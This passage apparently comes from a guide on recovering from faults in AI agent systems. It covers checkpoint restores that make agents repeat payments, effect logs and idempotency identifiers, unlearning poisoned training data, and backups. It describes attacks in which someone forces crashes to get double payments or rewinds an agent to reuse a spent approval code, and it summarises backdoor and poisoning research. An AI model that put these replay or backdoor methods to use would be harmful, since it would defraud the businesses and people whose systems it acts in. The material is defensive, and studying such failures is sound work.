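AgentRewind can't undo anything outside the agent's folder, such as a request to a bank. Worse, an agent that returns to a point before a payment no longer has a record of paying.

Ordinary software's standard protection against paying twice is to attach an identifier to each request. If the bank receives the same identifier again, it returns the earlier result instead of making another payment. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain why this can fail with an agent. Suppose an agent pays Bob $500 under an identifier it has just made up, then crashes, and the software restores a checkpoint from before the payment. The agent writes the request again with a new identifier, so the bank pays Bob another $500. If Bob controls a service that the agent contacts after paying, he can cause the crash deliberately and repeatedly.

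The researchers tested this with a simulated bank and an agent running on Qwen3-32B. The agent paid twice in all ten runs with a restoration and in none of the ten without one. The test is small, and the result partly follows from its design, because the agent chose the identifier after the checkpoint. An ordinary program that generated a random identifier at that point would also pay twice. A programmer can fix that by saving the identifier before sending the request. An agent may also change the wording and even the amount, because small rounding differences in the hardware can make a model write different text from the same input.

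Zheng and colleagues also looked for reports of such problems in 12 agent frameworks and coding tools and found at least 45, with at least one for each product. CrewAI users reported emails sent twice, n8n users reported repeated charges, and in Cursor, undoing one agent's work could reverse another's. Google's documentation for its agent toolkit warns that rewinding a session doesn't undo outside effects. None of the 12 guarantees that an action takes effect exactly once. The problem is clearly not limited to one design, although the number of reports isn't a failure rate and popular products will attract more of them.

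Restoring an agent to an earlier state can also let someone reuse a spent permission. Suppose a manager approves one payment and the agent receives a single-use code. A dishonest employee lets the payment go through, rewinds the agent to the moment after the approval, and tells it to pay someone else with the same code. In the researchers' tests, this attack worked both times when the service checked only that the code was genuine. It failed when the service kept its own list of used codes, because rewinding the agent doesn't change that list.

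### Logs, identifiers and corrections

The same principle applies to payments, so the record of what has happened must be kept where a restoration can't erase it. Zheng and colleagues propose an effect log, in which software between the agent and its tools records every irreversible action. After a restoration, a small language model compares each new request with the log. If the agent is asking for the same payment in different words, the software returns the earlier result instead of paying again. If the recipient has changed, the software blocks the request until somebody explicitly starts a new line of work.

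They haven't yet built or tested this system, and they acknowledge that the comparing model could make mistakes or be manipulated. For payments, the company doesn't need a model, because an ordinary program can compare the supplier, invoice number and amount. A model may be more useful for emails, where two differently worded messages can mean the same thing.

The program must write the log entry before it acts. If it pays first and crashes before writing the entry, the log will have no record of the payment. It should write "payment started", send the request, then record the result. If it finds a started payment with no result after a crash, it should check with the bank whether the payment went through before trying again.

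The company should also choose identifiers that don't depend on the agent. For example, a program could build one from O'Neill's supplier number and invoice number, so that every attempt to pay the same invoice has the same identifier, however the agent words its request. If an invoice is paid in instalments, each instalment needs its own identifier, which the program should take from the payment schedule. The identifiers protect the company only if the bank checks them, and only for as long as the bank keeps them.

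Corrections need the same treatment. If the company asks the agent to send 11 corrections and the agent crashes after the sixth, restarting it without a log could send six people a second copy. Repeating refunds this way would cost the company money. Even with a log, a person should approve the more important corrections, because the agent may still have false information in its context.

### Removing what a model has learned

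If the company trained a model on the bad batch, no list of passages can identify the damage, because training adjusts the model's weights using many examples together. Three remedies are available:

| Method | What it removes | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to earlier weights | Everything the model has learned since then | Loss of later legitimate training | Needs a version from before the bad data |
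| Retrain without the bad data | The effect of every file the company leaves out | A new training run | Any bad file that nobody found goes back in |
| Approximate unlearning | Ideally, only the effect of chosen files | Much less computing | May leave the bad behaviour or damage good behaviour |

Restoring earlier weights is the best choice when they exist. A company that fine-tunes somebody else's model usually has them, because it can keep the original. Some fine-tuning methods store all their changes in a small separate file called an adapter, and removing that file restores the original model exactly.

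Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights so that the model behaves as if it had never seen certain examples. Researchers developed it largely for privacy requests, in which a person asks a company to forget their data and the company knows exactly which data to remove. Poisoned examples are harder to remove because the attacker tries to hide them. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk et al., 2024) reports such failures, and *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) says they affected the leading methods of the time.

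Later results are mixed. *MUBox* (2025) tested several methods on a small image classifier and assumed the model's owner had already identified all the bad examples. Even then, success varied with the type of attack and the setting. One method preserved the model's accuracy when it had to forget 2,500 mislabelled images, but not 5,000. *DUP* (2025) works on language models. It looks for training examples that produce unusual patterns inside the model, then uses an adapter to remove the behaviour they taught. The paper reports good results even against attackers who adapted to the method.

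Finding the bad examples remains the main difficulty. Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that retraining, normally the most reliable way to make a model forget data, also fails if some of the poison remains in the data. Their method, which works from a partial list of bad examples, reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. According to *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026), existing methods get rapidly worse when the owner has identified less than 80% of the bad data.

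Whether retraining would work at an 80% detection rate depends on how many planted documents remain. In the 250-document experiment, 100 documents were too few to produce the behaviour, and 250 were enough at every model size tested. If an attacker planted 250 documents and the developer found and removed 80% of them, 50 would remain, so retraining would probably remove the behaviour. If the attacker had planted 1,250, 250 would remain, as many as were enough in the experiment. The thresholds may differ for other behaviours.

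Unlearning can even cause harm. In *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025), an attacker gave an image classifier two sets of training examples that taught it opposite responses to a hidden trigger. The two sets offset each other, so the model seemed normal. When its owner made it unlearn one set, the other took effect. An attacker with a legal right to have data deleted could in principle cause this with an ordinary deletion request. The demonstration used small images, and nobody has shown that the attack works on a large language model. Still, a company should test a model again after making it unlearn something.

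For the contracts, the simplest solution is not to train on them. If a rate in the index is wrong for a day, the company can remove it by deleting the passage, but deleting the passage won't remove the rate from a model that has already learned it.

### What the company needs beforehand

Recovery requires a clean copy from before the fault, and the company may not know when the fault began. Suppose it keeps daily snapshots of its index for 30 days. A false contract that arrived in March but affected no answer until September will be in all 30. A few older snapshots, such as one from each month of the past year, would cover a longer period at little cost. The original files offer more protection, because the company can rebuild the index from them at any time and leave out the bad ones. It can't rebuild an agent's memory or a model's earlier weights that way, so those need their own long-term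 copies.

At least one set of backups should be out of reach of the ingestion system and the agents. Otherwise an attacker who takes over a parser, or an agent that deletes the wrong folder, can destroy the backups along with the archive. Old backups also preserve personal data that the company may have promised to delete, so it should keep a list of those deletions and repeat them after any restoration.

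Early detection reduces both the work and the risk of running out of clean copies. In the example, six hours produced 11 suspect emails. At the same rate, 30 eight-hour working days would produce 440, and many of the recipients would have passed on the false rates. The company can't rely on buyers happening to check, so it could have somebody compare 20 random answers a day with the signed contracts. If 5% of answers were wrong, this would have about a 64% chance of finding at least one on the first day. If only one answer in 1,000 were wrong, it would take about seven weeks to reach a 50% chance.

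The company should also practise recovering from a bad load, so that it learns before an emergency whether a snapshot is incomplete, or unusable because the company has since changed the model that produces its embeddings. One good exercise is to load 50 invented contracts, each containing a phrase that appears nowhere else, into a test copy of the system. Employees and agents use the copy for a day, with its email and payment tools connected to simulations. The staff then try to remove every trace of the contracts while someone times them. If one of the phrases later turns up in a summary or a memory note, the provenance records have a gap at that point.
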